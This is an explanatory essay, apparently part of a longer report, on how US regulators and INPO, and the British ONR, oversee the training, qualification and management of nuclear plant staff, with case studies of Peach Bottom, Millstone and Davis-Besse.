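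That standard is more useful than a dictionary definition of character because an examiner can check it against evidence. A utility has abdicated knowledge if nobody on its staff can tell whether the contractor's concrete is sound. It has abdicated responsibility if its managers knew about the intimidation and left the contractor to deal with it.

The utility replaced Brown & Root in 1981. A dispute also arose that year over the utility's candour, because it had at first given the NRC only a few findings from a consultant's report of serious faults in Brown & Root's engineering. The licensing board ruled in 1984 that it had no grounds to refuse a licence for lack of character or competence, and it later reached the same conclusion after considering the consultant's report. The first reactor went into commercial service in 1988.

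In both cases the company replaced the people or the contractor at fault, and the NRC then approved the rest of the organization. This is reasonable if the aim is safe operation from now on, since refusing a licence to a reformed company protects nobody. But it also lets a company often answer doubts about its character by moving a few managers. Asselstine objected that nobody had asked why the same company kept having the same trouble.

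The NRC was fairly good at judging what it could count or inspect, such as staffing, training and lines of authority, but it found honesty harder to judge. It learned about the leak rates from a former operator and about the false answers from a lawsuit between two companies. Hearings with 13 parties and sworn witnesses had not revealed either in time for the first decision. Unit 1's long operation after 1985 suggests that the commissioners were right about the new organisation, although a company that had nearly tripled its staff under unusually close inspection might have done well under many different managers.

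### Degrees for senior operators

The commissioners also considered changing who could command a shift. In 1985 they let companies have one person serve as both senior reactor operator and shift technical advisor, if that person had a suitable degree. In 1986 they announced that they were considering a degree requirement for senior operators, and in December 1988 they proposed two alternative versions of a rule. Under the first, new senior reactor operators would need a bachelor's degree in engineering, engineering technology or a physical science. The second covered only shift supervisors and accepted some other engineering credentials.

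The argument for requiring a degree came from the accident. The crew at Unit 2 had followed their training, but it had not prepared them to reason about a situation their procedures did not cover. A degree would give the person in charge that ability. The requirement would also produce future plant managers who had both studied engineering and worked shifts.

Operators and companies objected that many of the best supervisors had come up through the Navy or the plant's own ranks and had no degree. A reactor operator with fifteen years at the controls could become a supervisor only by going back to college, and might leave instead. Graduates might treat shift work as a step toward an office job, so crews could end up with more education but less experience.

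Critics also said, correctly, that nobody had shown that operators with degrees performed better. Such evidence was hard to get because serious accidents are too rare to use for comparing crews, and routine operation seldom requires the kind of reasoning that a degree is supposed to provide. Simulator tests might have helped, although a crew's performance on a simulator also depends on practice and teamwork.

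In August 1989 the commissioners dropped the rule and issued a nonbinding policy statement instead. They said that each shift should combine academic knowledge with substantial operating experience, and they encouraged companies to help their operators earn degrees. Companies could still rely on a separate advisor for engineering knowledge, as they had since 1979, and let a supervisor without a degree command the shift.

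## Training accreditation by the US industry, from 1979

The NRC toughened its examinations after Three Mile Island, but only the people who run the control room took them. Mechanics, chemists and the operators who turn valves elsewhere in the plant took no federal test. In 1979 many utilities spent most of their training resources on control-room operators and gave the others little attention, according to a chronology by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The NRC keeps the chronology on file with a staff memo, Persensky's *INPO Accreditation Training* (1985).

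The utilities founded INPO late in 1979 to improve the safety and reliability of all their nuclear plants, and its original charter included accrediting training. That October, the Kemeny Commission had recommended accredited training institutions for operators and their supervisors. In December, President Carter asked INPO to develop a programme for accrediting training, with help from the Department of Energy.

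The utilities also had reason to fear that the federal government would act if they didn't. In 1980 Congress told the Department of Energy to consider a national academy that would train a corps of nuclear professionals. The department decided a year later that existing efforts were enough. In January 1985 Senator Daniel Moynihan introduced a bill for a federal academy. That September INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent him the charter of an academy the industry was setting up and assured him that INPO was not trying to pre-empt his bill.

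The industry's National Academy for Nuclear Training consists of the utilities' own training centres, an accrediting board, a council of utility managers and INPO's training division. It uses the utilities' centres because an INPO task force recommended in 1981 that each utility teach its own staff. A plant becomes a branch of the academy when it earns its first accreditation, and may then issue certificates to its graduates. A utility that loses accreditation can lose its membership of the academy and of INPO.

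### What accreditation looks for

INPO's standard is based on the systematic approach to training, which the NRC's staff had also proposed to adopt from the Department of Defense. The approach has five elements. Suppose a plant wants its unlicensed operators to be able to start a diesel generator by hand when the control room cannot start it remotely.

1. Trainers analyse the job. They list its tasks and what each one demands, and find that a manual start is rare but vital.
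2. They derive learning objectives from the analysis, for example that the operator can start the generator from its local panel, using the procedure, without prompting.
3. They design the training around those objectives and carry it out, with a lesson on the starting system and practice at the panel.
4. They test whether each trainee has mastered the objectives.
5. They evaluate the programme by how its graduates perform on the job, and revise it. If crews keep fumbling the same valve, the lesson changes.

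INPO finished an industry-wide analysis of key plant jobs in July 1985, after spending four years and more than 10 million dollars of the utilities' money on it. Each plant could then adapt the results.

The method suits work that trainers can break down into tasks and watch people do, but it is harder to apply to jobs that consist largely of judgement. When the NRC later proposed to make the method compulsory, some companies that commented argued that job analysis alone was not enough of a basis for training shift supervisors, shift technical advisors, technical staff and managers.

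### From self-evaluation to the accrediting board

INPO published its accreditation procedures in May 1982, and the first programmes, at Duke Power's Oconee plant in South Carolina, earned accreditation in August 1983. The papers filed with Persensky describe how the process worked in 1985, and its main stages are still in use.

The utility first evaluates its own programmes against INPO's objectives, corrects the weaknesses it finds and sends INPO a report. INPO staff admitted to the NRC in 1985 that most of the early reports had not accurately described the utilities' deficiencies.

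INPO then sent a team of its own specialists and experienced people from other utilities for a five-day visit. Before arriving, the team read the self-evaluation and the plant's mishap reports from the previous six months. At the plant they studied lesson plans and job analyses, sat in on classes and interviewed managers and instructors. The team wrote a report, and the utility wrote a response to each finding.

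Both documents went to the National Nuclear Accrediting Board, which decides on accreditation. Under its 1985 charter, the board was to have 15 to 20 members, from whom the chairman picked five for each case: two from utilities, one from industrial training outside the nuclear industry, one from a college or university, and one nominated by the NRC. The panel questioned the utility's senior executives, plant managers and training managers. Accreditation needed three votes, so the two utility members could not grant it alone, but if both voted in favour, all three of the other members had to vote against it to stop it.

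INPO still has a large role in the board's work. Its president appoints the chairman and, after consulting the chairman, the members. An INPO manager serves as secretary and may attend the deliberations but cannot vote. The board keeps its proceedings confidential.

In 1985 accreditation lasted four years, with a written status report after two. When it expired, the utility had to go through the process again. A board dissatisfied at renewal can put a programme on probation for a set period, during which INPO monitors the plant's corrective plan. It can also withdraw accreditation. As of January 2026, no board had ever withdrawn accreditation over deficiencies in a programme, according to the NRC's inspection procedure for training, *Training and Qualification Effectiveness* (2026).

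Ten kinds of training programme needed accreditation in 1985. They covered jobs from reactor operator to chemistry technician, plus a final group called "on-site technical staff and managers". INPO now presents them to the board in two sets, operations and technical.

INPO was due to replace the team visit on 1 July 2023 with a "Continuum Visit – Accreditation Readiness Review" (NRC, *Report on the Effectiveness of Training at Operating Power Reactors*, 2023). The new process combines accreditation with continuous monitoring and with INPO's evaluations of plant performance, which produce the ratings that put pressure on utility executives. A series of site visits would replace the single one and still cover every part of the old process over an accreditation cycle (Miller, *Summary of the 2023 Annual United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission/Institute of Nuclear*, 2023). USA, an alliance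 of utilities, wrote that INPO also planned to cut steps of little value.

Frequent visits give a plant less chance to look good by preparing for a single week's visit. The change may also weaken the board's hearing, because INPO and plant staff now hold "readiness activities" beforehand, partly to get those involved to agree on the main points in the report. This should prevent disputes about facts, but it also makes it harder for the board to find what the agreed account leaves out.

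### Section 306 and the policy statement

Meanwhile, Section 306 of the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which became law in January 1983, had given the NRC 12 months to issue "regulations, or other appropriate Commission regulatory guidance" on the training and qualifications of plant staff. These had to "establish" instructional requirements for the companies' training programmes. Congress added the section on the last day of the session, without sending it through a committee.

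The NRC's staff proposed a rule in February 1984, a month after the deadline. Eugene Wilkinson, INPO's retiring president, warned the commissioners that going ahead would halt most of the industry's accreditation work and "end the march to excellence". Other industry representatives argued that once the NRC set a minimum, companies would aim only to meet it. They also pledged to have ten programmes at each plant ready for accreditation. The NRC's own history gives two deadlines for this pledge, the end of 1985 and the end of 1986.

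The commissioners largely gave way. In March 1985 they issued a policy statement that called the five elements essential to acceptable training, endorsed INPO's accreditation programme and put off any rule for at least two years. The NRC promised to keep monitoring, and its observers accompanied INPO's teams and attended board meetings. NRC staff also audited training at eight utilities that already had accredited programmes. Pate promised to publicly name any utility that missed INPO's deadlines. By early 1986 INPO had accredited 131 programmes at 31 sites.

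In November 1988 the NRC concluded that the industry's programme was working and reissued the statement with small changes.

### Public Citizen v. NRC

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had asked the NRC in 1986 for binding regulations and sued before the agency answered. The federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case in 1988 because the deadline for challenging the 1985 statement had passed and the NRC had not yet refused the group's request when it sued. The reissued statement gave the group another chance to sue, and it did so within 60 days.

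The dispute was over the wording of section 306. The NRC argued that Congress had let it choose between regulations and guidance, and that guidance could be advisory. Wald (1990), writing for a three-judge panel in *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, agreed that "guidance" was ambiguous. But she held that whichever form the NRC chose had to establish requirements, which are binding. She found that the NRC should have used the clear word "requirements" to interpret the ambiguous word "guidance", but had done the reverse.

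The NRC also argued that its statement worked as a requirement in practice, since a company that ignored it could face enforcement. The NRC's lawyer conceded at the hearing that ignoring the statement could not by itself justify a penalty. The agency would first have to prove, under some other rule, that the plant was unsafe. Wald replied that most companies might well comply voluntarily, but that calling this a requirement would "mock the word".

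The agency and the industry also revived the argument that companies would settle for a legal minimum. The judges declined to weigh that argument. Congress had chosen the means, Wald wrote, so the industry should take it to Congress.

The ruling was a limited defeat for the NRC. When the full court declined to rehear the case, Judge Williams, joined by three colleagues, wrote that the panel had misread the statute, but that the NRC could probably write regulations that kept most of the flexibility it wanted. The government took up the suggestion. In its October 1990 brief, *Nuclear Management and Resources Council, Inc. v. Public Citizen*, the Justice Department supported an industry appeal to the Supreme Court, but explained that the NRC had not appealed because it hoped to comply with as little disruption to the industry's programme as possible. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case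 that November.

### The 1993 rule and the missing managers

In 1991 the NRC's staff drafted a rule that the commissioners unanimously rejected as "highly prescriptive". They told the staff to require a systematic approach to training and to cover only the jobs that the industry already accredited. The NRC published the final rule, 10 CFR 50.120, in April 1993, and plants had to comply by that November. Accredited programmes satisfied it from the start, so training at existing plants changed little. But a company without a systematic training programme was now in breach of a regulation, whether or not the NRC could show that its plant was unsafe.

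The rule names nine job categories:

- unlicensed operators
- shift supervisors
- shift technical advisors
- instrument and control technicians
- electrical maintenance staff
- mechanical maintenance staff
- radiation protection technicians
- chemistry technicians
- engineering support personnel.

Reactor operators and senior reactor operators are absent because Part 55 already governed their training.

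Plant managers are absent for a different reason. The draft rule, like the policy statement before it, had a category called "technical staff and managers". Several commenters, nearly all of them from the industry, objected that INPO's current programme did not include managers and asked the NRC to rename the category, and the NRC agreed. In the notice sent for publication with *Implementation of Commission Action* (Bahadur, 1993), the NRC explained that the new title did not change the rule's scope. The rule did not cover even assistant shift supervisors.

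So the rule does not require a company to analyse the job of the plant manager or any executive, set objectives for it, or test anyone on them. Section 306 might have supported a wider rule, since it referred to "supervisors" in general. But the commissioners had limited the rule to what the industry already did, and INPO was not accrediting the training of managers.

According to Miller, INPO ran about 100 leadership seminars and courses in 2022 for some 1,800 people, from first-line supervisors to members of boards of directors. The subjects included reactor technology and operational risk, which were taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

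Accreditation also affects managers because they have to defend their training programmes before the accrediting board. An executive who can't explain why maintenance errors keep recurring, or what the company changed after the last one, is likely to do badly at the hearing. This puts some pressure on executives to know what goes on in the training department, but accreditation does not test whether they understand reactor safety.

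### If a plant loses accreditation

NRC inspectors use Inspection Procedure 41500 to judge training programmes when something has gone wrong. The current version took effect on 15 January 2026 and replaced one from 1995.

Probation does not count as a breach of the rules, since the board accredits programmes to a "standard of excellence" above the legal minimum. NRC staff read INPO's report, discuss it with the company and decide whether the problems affect safety. If not, the NRC need do nothing more. The inspector's public report records only that someone reviewed the accreditation report, so people living near the plant would not learn from it that a programme was on probation.

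Withdrawal is more serious, because the NRC could no longer assume that the company was complying with the training rule. The company would have to explain how it still complied or would return to compliance, in detail that matched the seriousness of the problems. The NRC would normally then plan an inspection, and inspectors would check the programme against the five elements using the agency's own criteria. Until the plant regained accreditation, the NRC would reconsider at least once a year how often and how widely to inspect.

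The procedure does not require the plant to shut down, and it allows the NRC to take no further action if the problems matter very little for safety. The earlier procedure required an immediate inspection if a withdrawal was caused by a breakdown in the systematic approach. Under the 2026 version, the company makes its case first, and the NRC decides what kind of inspection to do based on the response. Nobody knows how well either version would work, because the board has never given the NRC a reason to use the procedure.

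### Starting again at Palisades

Losing accreditation is still a practical obstacle to running a plant, as Holtec found when it decided to reopen Palisades, a single-reactor plant on the shore of Lake Michigan. Entergy closed the plant in May 2022 and transferred the licence to subsidiaries of Holtec, which planned to dismantle it. Holtec later changed its mind and in late 2023 began seeking the NRC's approval to restart the reactor.

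Training was the first major technical job of the Palisades restart, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades training centre gains INPO accreditation* (mid-2025). A team from Westinghouse, the reactor and services company, worked with a training contractor to rebuild the programmes from October 2023. More than 50 senior trainers delivered over 178,000 hours of instruction and covered more than 1,000 topics in 18 months. INPO and the NRC inspected the work several times. The board accredited the programmes in stages, ending with maintenance and technical training after an in-person hearing. At the time, Holtec planned to restart the reactor by the end of 2025.

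Westinghouse wrote that the plant's senior leaders had to prove to the board that the plant met the required standards, which is more than the training rule requires of them. They had to do this before the reactor could run, when a refusal would have delayed the company without harming the public. The accounts of the hearing come from the companies involved, and because the board's hearings are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how hard the questions were.

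World Nuclear News reported that operators must train at an accredited institution before a plant can receive fuel. The NRC, however, treats accreditation as one way of meeting its training rules, so Holtec could in principle have asked the agency to evaluate an unaccredited programme. But every operating American reactor had accredited training as of the NRC's 2023 report, and Holtec was in a hurry, so it had little reason to do otherwise.

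### Did the NRC give away its duty?

Critics can point out that Congress told the NRC to see to the training of plant workers, but an institute belonging to the utilities does most of the checking. The agency's own documents support much of this. The NRC's *Annual Report on the Effectiveness of Training in the Nuclear Industry* (2004) says that the agency monitors accreditation "in lieu of" inspecting programmes for compliance with the systematic approach. In 2003 the NRC carried out no special inspections of training.

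Some early doubts came from inside the NRC. After INPO briefed the agency's staff in May 1985, Persensky listed weaknesses in accreditation. INPO did not check whether trainees met the NRC's entry requirements. It did not seem to ensure that examinations were reliable or tested the learning objectives. The board had never turned a programme away, because INPO sent it only those it was confident would pass.

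The NRC replies that it kept the power to act and uses the industry's work to decide where to look. It examines reactor operators itself and inspects their continuing training. Its observers attended 19 of the board's 20 meetings between May 2022 and May 2023, though they joined only one team visit in 2022. An inspector who sees poor work can check whether training was the cause. The agency also argues that relying on the industry's work leaves inspectors more time for plants with known problems, which is a fair point, since they would otherwise have to read lesson plans at every site.

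The observers' findings were mostly reassuring. In 2003 they praised board members for asking probing questions and for being sceptical of glowing reports from INPO's teams. But one observer noticed that, just before a utility came in, board members asked INPO's staff what harm probation would do to the plant. The NRC raised this with INPO to make sure that such worries would not sway the board's decisions.

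The NRC's main evidence that training works is that inspectors rarely blame it. In 2022 they attributed 6 of 425 findings to training, and all six were of very low safety significance. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because an inspector who finds a badly repaired pump may blame poor work practices when the mechanic was in fact poorly trained. According to the 2004 report, the NRC could not tell how many errors of skill and decision-making came from training. The agency also seldom inspects training directly, so it has fewer chances to find fault with it.

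The board has never withdrawn an accreditation. This may be because probation frightens companies into repairing their programmes in time, or because the board is unwilling to use a penalty that would embarrass a member of INPO and worry the NRC. The growth in training after 1979 favours the first explanation. By INPO's count, a typical plant went from one coordinator and a few instructors to an average of 24 instructors in about five years, and the industry went from 10 simulators to 44. The utilities did this before any rule on accreditation existed, but while Congress was threatening to act.

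The complaint is therefore right about the daily checking but wrong about the legal power, which the NRC has held in enforceable form since 1993. The court ruled only that advice was not enough, and did not bar the agency from relying on INPO. Accreditation went on as before under the binding rule, contrary to the industry's prediction that such a rule would destroy its initiative. But the commissioners had written the rule to fit existing programmes, so this does not show what a stricter rule would have done.

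## Peer pressure on US executives and boards, 1987 to today

No US rule requires a utility's chief executive to pass a test, and INPO's training accreditation does not even cover the plant manager. INPO instead grades the plant, tells the chief executive the grade, and relies largely on pride and embarrassment to motivate both of them.

### How INPO grades a plant

About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people visits each American plant, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). The team includes INPO staff and people from other utilities, among them senior reactor operators and an executive. They watch crews on the simulator and follow maintenance and engineering work, while the team manager focuses on the plant's leaders and safety culture. They measure the plant against INPO's standard of excellence, so a plant that breaks no NRC rule can still do badly.

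The utility receives a written report and a grade from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety). Grading grew out of a 1983 workshop where INPO gave each chief executive a set of indicators for their plants. INPO's board then approved an overall assessment after every evaluation, which the team would share privately with the chief executive at the closing meeting. Teams often also use that meeting to pass on subjective impressions.

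INPO's grades would matter less to chief executives if each saw only their own. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the American political scientist Joseph Rees, describes a closed session at the executives' yearly meeting in which INPO's president showed them every plant's grade by name. A chief executive might have lawyers dispute an NRC violation for months, but at this session had to sit with longtime colleagues while they all saw whose plant had the lowest grade.

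Insurance adds a financial motive. The utilities own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company that insures their plants against damage. They have told INPO to share their evaluation reports with NEIL, which checks them for anything that could make a plant uninsurable. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which studied INPO as a model for oil companies, reported in 2011 that good INPO grades also lower premiums, though INPO's own account doesn't mention this. Executives probably care more about keeping their coverage than about a discount, because the NRC requires every plant to carry property insurance.

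INPO now also monitors plants between visits, using operating data that all plants report in the same form. Jeff Place, an INPO executive vice president, described the system in an interview, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). INPO sorts plants into four categories. Nearly 70 per cent are in the one that needs the least attention, and INPO wants 90 per cent there by 2030. If it reached that target, outsiders could not tell whether it had helped plants improve or judged them more leniently.

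### Headquarters and the boardroom

INPO also evaluates head offices. Companies with several plants ask for a corporate evaluation every four to six years, while a company with one plant gets one only if it asks or INPO thinks it necessary. The evaluators look at the standards headquarters sets, how it oversees its plants, and whether functions such as purchasing and personnel support the plants. INPO did three corporate evaluations in 2006, compared with 33 plant evaluations and peer reviews. Place told Gallier that the NRC doesn't typically examine corporate performance, so these evaluations may be the closest outside scrutiny many head offices get.

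If a utility ignores INPO's findings, INPO's president can take the matter to the utility's chief executive and then to its board of directors. The last step is to suspend the utility's membership, which would make insurance harder to get. As of 2007, INPO had never taken that step.

Courses are a gentler form of peer pressure. INPO runs seminars for new plant managers and for chief executives. Its four-week reactor technology course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is meant for utility executives from outside the nuclear business. Directors have their own course at Emory University's business school in Atlanta. Emory Executive Education's *Goizueta Directors Institute* describes the 2025 programme, which began on a Tuesday evening, ended early that Thursday afternoon and cost $5,000. Executives and INPO leaders taught directors practical ways to oversee a nuclear company, how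 nuclear power differs from other businesses, and how to strengthen safety culture and the value of the company's nuclear assets.

The course is long enough for a director to learn which questions to ask, but probably not to judge the answers. Its announcement mentions no test. The NRC doesn't require attendance, and INPO doesn't list it among its members' duties. The course drew 84 people between its start in 2006 and September 2007, about three for each of INPO's 27 member companies, though some came from foreign utilities.

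### Peach Bottom

INPO warned the leaders of the Philadelphia Electric Company for more than two years before the NRC shut the two-reactor plant the company ran at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a letter that the company's president, Austin (1988), later forwarded to the NRC.

In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found that the plant's performance was declining. They reported that supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work, and that the plant's managers expected headquarters to overrule them if they enforced high standards. The evaluators gave these findings to James Everett, the chairman and chief executive, and John Austin, then chief operating officer. A year later INPO gave the plant its lowest grade, and Everett and Austin reacted so defensively that Pate wrote Everett a special letter. Pate met both men privately in April 1986.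 In June the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors. In November the NRC's chairman also met Everett privately, and INPO raised the plant's grade to 4.

Late in 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric, which had designed the reactors, to sit with the crews and make them more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers told managers what they saw on shift, and when that changed nothing they went to the NRC. According to the NRC's *Shutdown Order Issued Because Licensed Operators Asleep While on Duty* (1987), the agency heard on 24 March 1987 that operators had been sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered Unit 3 to shut down within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already shut for refuelling.

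The company interviewed many of the staff but wrote no analysis of what they said. INPO got access to the interviews that December, after Austin resisted, and its reviewer found a seven-inch stack of paper. At least one witness described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep. Others described video games, rubber-band fights, and a quality inspector whom the crew threw out of the room and then laughed about. Some of the shift technical advisors also slept on duty. All the operators had passed the NRC's examination and held its licences.

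The company's first recovery plan put most of the blame on the operators. In August 1987 Pate told a special committee of the board that the company's approach to running nuclear plants had not fundamentally changed. In September Lando Zech, the NRC's chairman, publicly rebuked the executives. His spokesman called it the strongest tongue-lashing he had heard Zech give, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). Austin told one of the company's industry advisers that the NRC's reaction was about what he had expected. That month INPO again gave the plant a 5. When INPO's team presented its findings in October, Everett asked, in effect, why they were telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganised.

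On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote to Robert Harrison, the director who chaired the special committee. He called the crews' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" but placed overall responsibility on headquarters. The company had removed shift supervisors and the plant manager, but nobody in the corporate organisation seemed to have faced consequences. He argued that moving the same executives into different positions would change little. He enclosed copies for every director and asked Everett to pass the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

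Austin sent the letter to the NRC on 29 January and noted that it raised no new substantive issues. He resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (TMIA, 2019). Everett left the same year, and the board brought in a new chief executive from another utility. The NRC proposed a $1.25 million fine and held that all levels of plant management had known or should have known that operators were sleeping on the job. It also fined 33 present or former operators between $500 and $1,000 each, the first civil penalties it had imposed on individual operators, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reported. The NRC let the plant restart in 1989. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. One commissioner abstained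 from the vote because he had once sat on Philadelphia Electric's board.

Peach Bottom is the best-known evidence that INPO can influence a board, because the president resigned 23 days after Pate wrote. But the directors were also dealing with an idle plant and an NRC that had already rejected the company's explanation. INPO had tried for 27 months to change the company with only grades and private meetings, and had failed.

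Pate's advice also had a weakness. He thought the company was setting up too many groups to watch the plant from outside the chain of command, which could undermine line managers, and he urged it to cut them back. He pointed out that the six engineers had been a measure of this kind, but they were also the people who told the NRC.

### Millstone

Engineers at Northeast Utilities, which ran the three reactors at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, had complained for years that the company ignored safety problems and punished people who raised them. INPO's regular evaluations had not resolved these complaints. In 1996, with all three reactors shut, the NRC ordered the company to hire two independent teams, subject to the agency's approval. One had to check that the plant matched its design documents and that repairs had worked, and the other had to watch how managers treated employees who raised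 concerns. Both reported to the NRC as well as to the company, largely in public.

Unit 3 restarted in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999, and the company retired Unit 1. The NRC made the outside teams' approval part of its restart decision, so managers could not treat their findings as advice. This is stricter oversight than INPO's, but it came only after the plant had failed.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle, one of the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, when they saw it tip sideways. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack and corroded a hole in the steel. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* says the cavity covered 20 to 30 square inches and went through the full 6.63-inch thickness of the steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining,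 not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, had kept the coolant in. The US Government Accountability Office called this the most serious safety issue in the industry since Three Mile Island (GAO 2004).

FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary, FENOC, investigated what its people had known. It interviewed more than 120 people and reviewed some 700 documents. FENOC's *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002) gives a timeline of the warnings:

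- In 1996 staff reported mounds of boric acid on the vessel head, which nobody had fully cleaned. They closed the report almost three years later.
- In 1998 they found lumps the size of a fist.
- In 1999 rust was clogging the filters on a radiation monitor, and an outside laboratory suggested that a steam leak was the likely source.
- In 2000 they found large deposits that had flowed like lava out of the openings around the head.
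- By 2001 they were changing the filters every day or two. They had once changed them monthly.

Staff had already documented most of this. FENOC's investigators concluded that since the mid-1990s managers had focused on production and had treated meeting the NRC's minimum requirements as proof of safety. Bonuses for senior people rewarded production more than safety, and managers seldom went inside the containment building to look.

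Ignorance also played a part. The working notes in the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002) record that a former vice president had not thought acid on the reactor head important. The NRC and most of the industry agreed with him, because dry boric acid does little harm. Tests had shown that wet acid could corrode about four inches of steel a year, but few people knew of them, even at the NRC. A stricter qualification standard would probably have taught the vice president the same mistaken view.

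After another plant found dangerous cracks in 2001, the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of that year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its plant's spring refuelling. The NRC prepared an order to shut the plant, then accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002.

INPO does not publish its grades, so outsiders cannot readily learn how it rated Davis-Besse. But INPO wrote in 2007 that it had not given any plant a 5, the lowest grade, for over a decade, so Davis-Besse did not get one while its vessel head was corroding. The NRC did no better. According to *Rapid Regulator Response*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the agency, the NRC announced that the plant was a top performer on the same day in April 2002 that it reported how badly the corrosion had cut safety margins.

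INPO moved faster once the hole at Davis-Besse was known. Its confidential report reached the New York Times that November. According to *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002), INPO warned utilities that putting production ahead of safety could be a problem across the industry. INPO told every plant to take its managers through the case and later checked that they had.

FENOC installed a new senior management team at Davis-Besse and promised to revise the bonus scheme. Its August 2002 plan included no task for FirstEnergy's directors, although a board can change how senior people are paid. The NRC's conditions also applied mainly to FENOC, the operating company. According to the NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*, the plant had to stay shut until FENOC had replaced the vessel head and changed the safety culture. It restarted in 2004. The NRC then required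 20 assessments by outsiders and kept up extra inspections until 2009. FirstEnergy paid more than $5 million in NRC fines and $28 million in a settlement with the Justice Department.

### Can peers police managers?

Rees's title, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to the strongest argument that utilities can police one another. The public doesn't distinguish one utility's reactors from another's, so a serious accident anywhere threatens every company's licence to operate. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if damages from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance, the owners of all the other reactors must help pay. A chief executive therefore has good reason to want a careless rival corrected, and experienced operators are hard to fool.

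American plants improved under this system. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 per cent of its maximum output and had six automatic shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91 per cent, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. INPO deserves some of the credit, but tougher NRC rules and the money utilities could make from higher output also contributed. High output is also a poor measure of caution, since Davis-Besse's managers were pursuing it while the filters clogged.

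Secrecy helps INPO get candid answers. Utilities send it more than 2,000 reports of mishaps and faults a year, and they might send fewer if newspapers could read them. But it also means people living near a plant can't press for changes, and nobody outside the industry can check how often a low grade leads to a better plant or a new executive. Peach Bottom's grades became public only because Pate had asked the company to send his letter to the NRC.

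Rees thought that INPO's influence depended on the NRC standing behind it, and the Peach Bottom case supports his view. A chief executive who doesn't mind embarrassment can ignore a bad INPO grade for years, but can't ignore an NRC order to shut down.

Davis-Besse showed another limit of peer pressure, which is that peers tend to share assumptions. An INPO reviewer in 2000 might well have come from a plant that also relied on visual inspections to find leaking nozzles, and so had no particular reason to object.

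## Britain: suitably qualified persons and the intelligent customer, from the 1990s

British licensees decide for themselves who is competent, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) inspects how they decide. This works only if a licensee knows enough to judge people and their work. During the 1990s, British inspectors began to doubt that some licensees still knew enough, because those licensees had cut so many jobs and handed so much work to contractors.

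### Duties in the licence, arrangements by the company

A British site licence has 36 standard conditions. Most set only a goal, which the licensee meets through its own procedures, or "arrangements". As ONR's *Licence Condition 24* explains, inspectors check whether a company complies with both the conditions and its own arrangements. Inspectors can therefore fault a company for ignoring a procedure it wrote itself.

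Four conditions deal with competence:

| Condition | What the licensee must do |
|---|---|
| 10 (training) | Train everyone on site who is responsible for operations that may affect safety |
| 12 (suitably qualified and duly authorised persons) | Let only suitably qualified and experienced persons (SQEPs) do work that may affect safety, and appoint duly authorised persons where appropriate |
| 26 (control and supervision) | Allow operations that may affect safety only under a SQEP it has appointed to control and supervise them |
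| 36 (organisational capability) | Provide enough money and people to operate safely, and control any change to its organisation or resources that may affect safety |

Under conditions 10 and 12, ONR can require the company to submit any part of the arrangements for approval. After that, the company cannot change that part unless ONR agrees.

ONR also writes guides to help its inspectors judge these arrangements consistently. ONR acknowledges in *Technical inspection guides* that licensees can use the guides to learn what it expects. A company may choose another method, but must then persuade inspectors that it works. So British licensees probably have less freedom than the short text of the conditions suggests.

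### From a job description to a named person

A SQEP is someone who has formally demonstrated the knowledge, skill and attitudes that a safety-related job needs, according to ONR's *Licence Condition 12*. Take an engineer who joins a plant to maintain its instruments. ONR's *Training and Assuring Personnel Competence* (2022) expects the company to go through roughly these steps:

1. It analyses the job, as American plants do for accreditation, and lists the competences required. These include communication and a readiness to challenge others as well as technical skill.
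2. It compares the list with what the engineer can already do, and trains her in the rest. It may waive some training, but must still assess her to the same standard.
3. A competent person, preferably not her trainer, assesses her. A written paper can show that she understands a circuit, but she has to repair one to show that she can.
4. Her managers decide which tasks she may do. In ONR's own example, an engineer may work on most instruments but not on the guard lines, the circuits that shut down the reactor automatically.
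5. The company records the result and reassesses her at set intervals. The intervals should be shorter if a task matters more to safety, or if she does it so seldom that she could forget how.

Her line manager remains responsible for her competence throughout, and the company's training department supports the manager.

Duly authorised persons directly control or supervise the operations that matter most to safety, so they also need to know the plant's safety case. The company assesses each candidate and issues an appointment letter, which may limit what the person can authorise. It keeps a register of postholders and their duties, qualifications, training and experience. Under condition 26, a company could not properly start a safety-related test if nobody it had appointed to supervise that test was available.

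Inspectors check a sample of the records for expired assessments. They also walk around the plant with people on the register, ask them to explain their jobs, and compare their answers with the written job descriptions. If ONR considers a duly authorised person unfit, it can notify the company, which must then stop that person from acting in the role. Condition 12 does not give ONR this power over other SQEPs.

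### Compared with a state examination

An American candidate who fails the NRC's examination cannot work the controls, even if their employer considers them ready. In Britain, the company that needs the operator also decides whether they are ready. Its assessors may be independent of the training department, but they still work for the company. Each licensee also sets its own pass standard, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether one plant is stricter than another.

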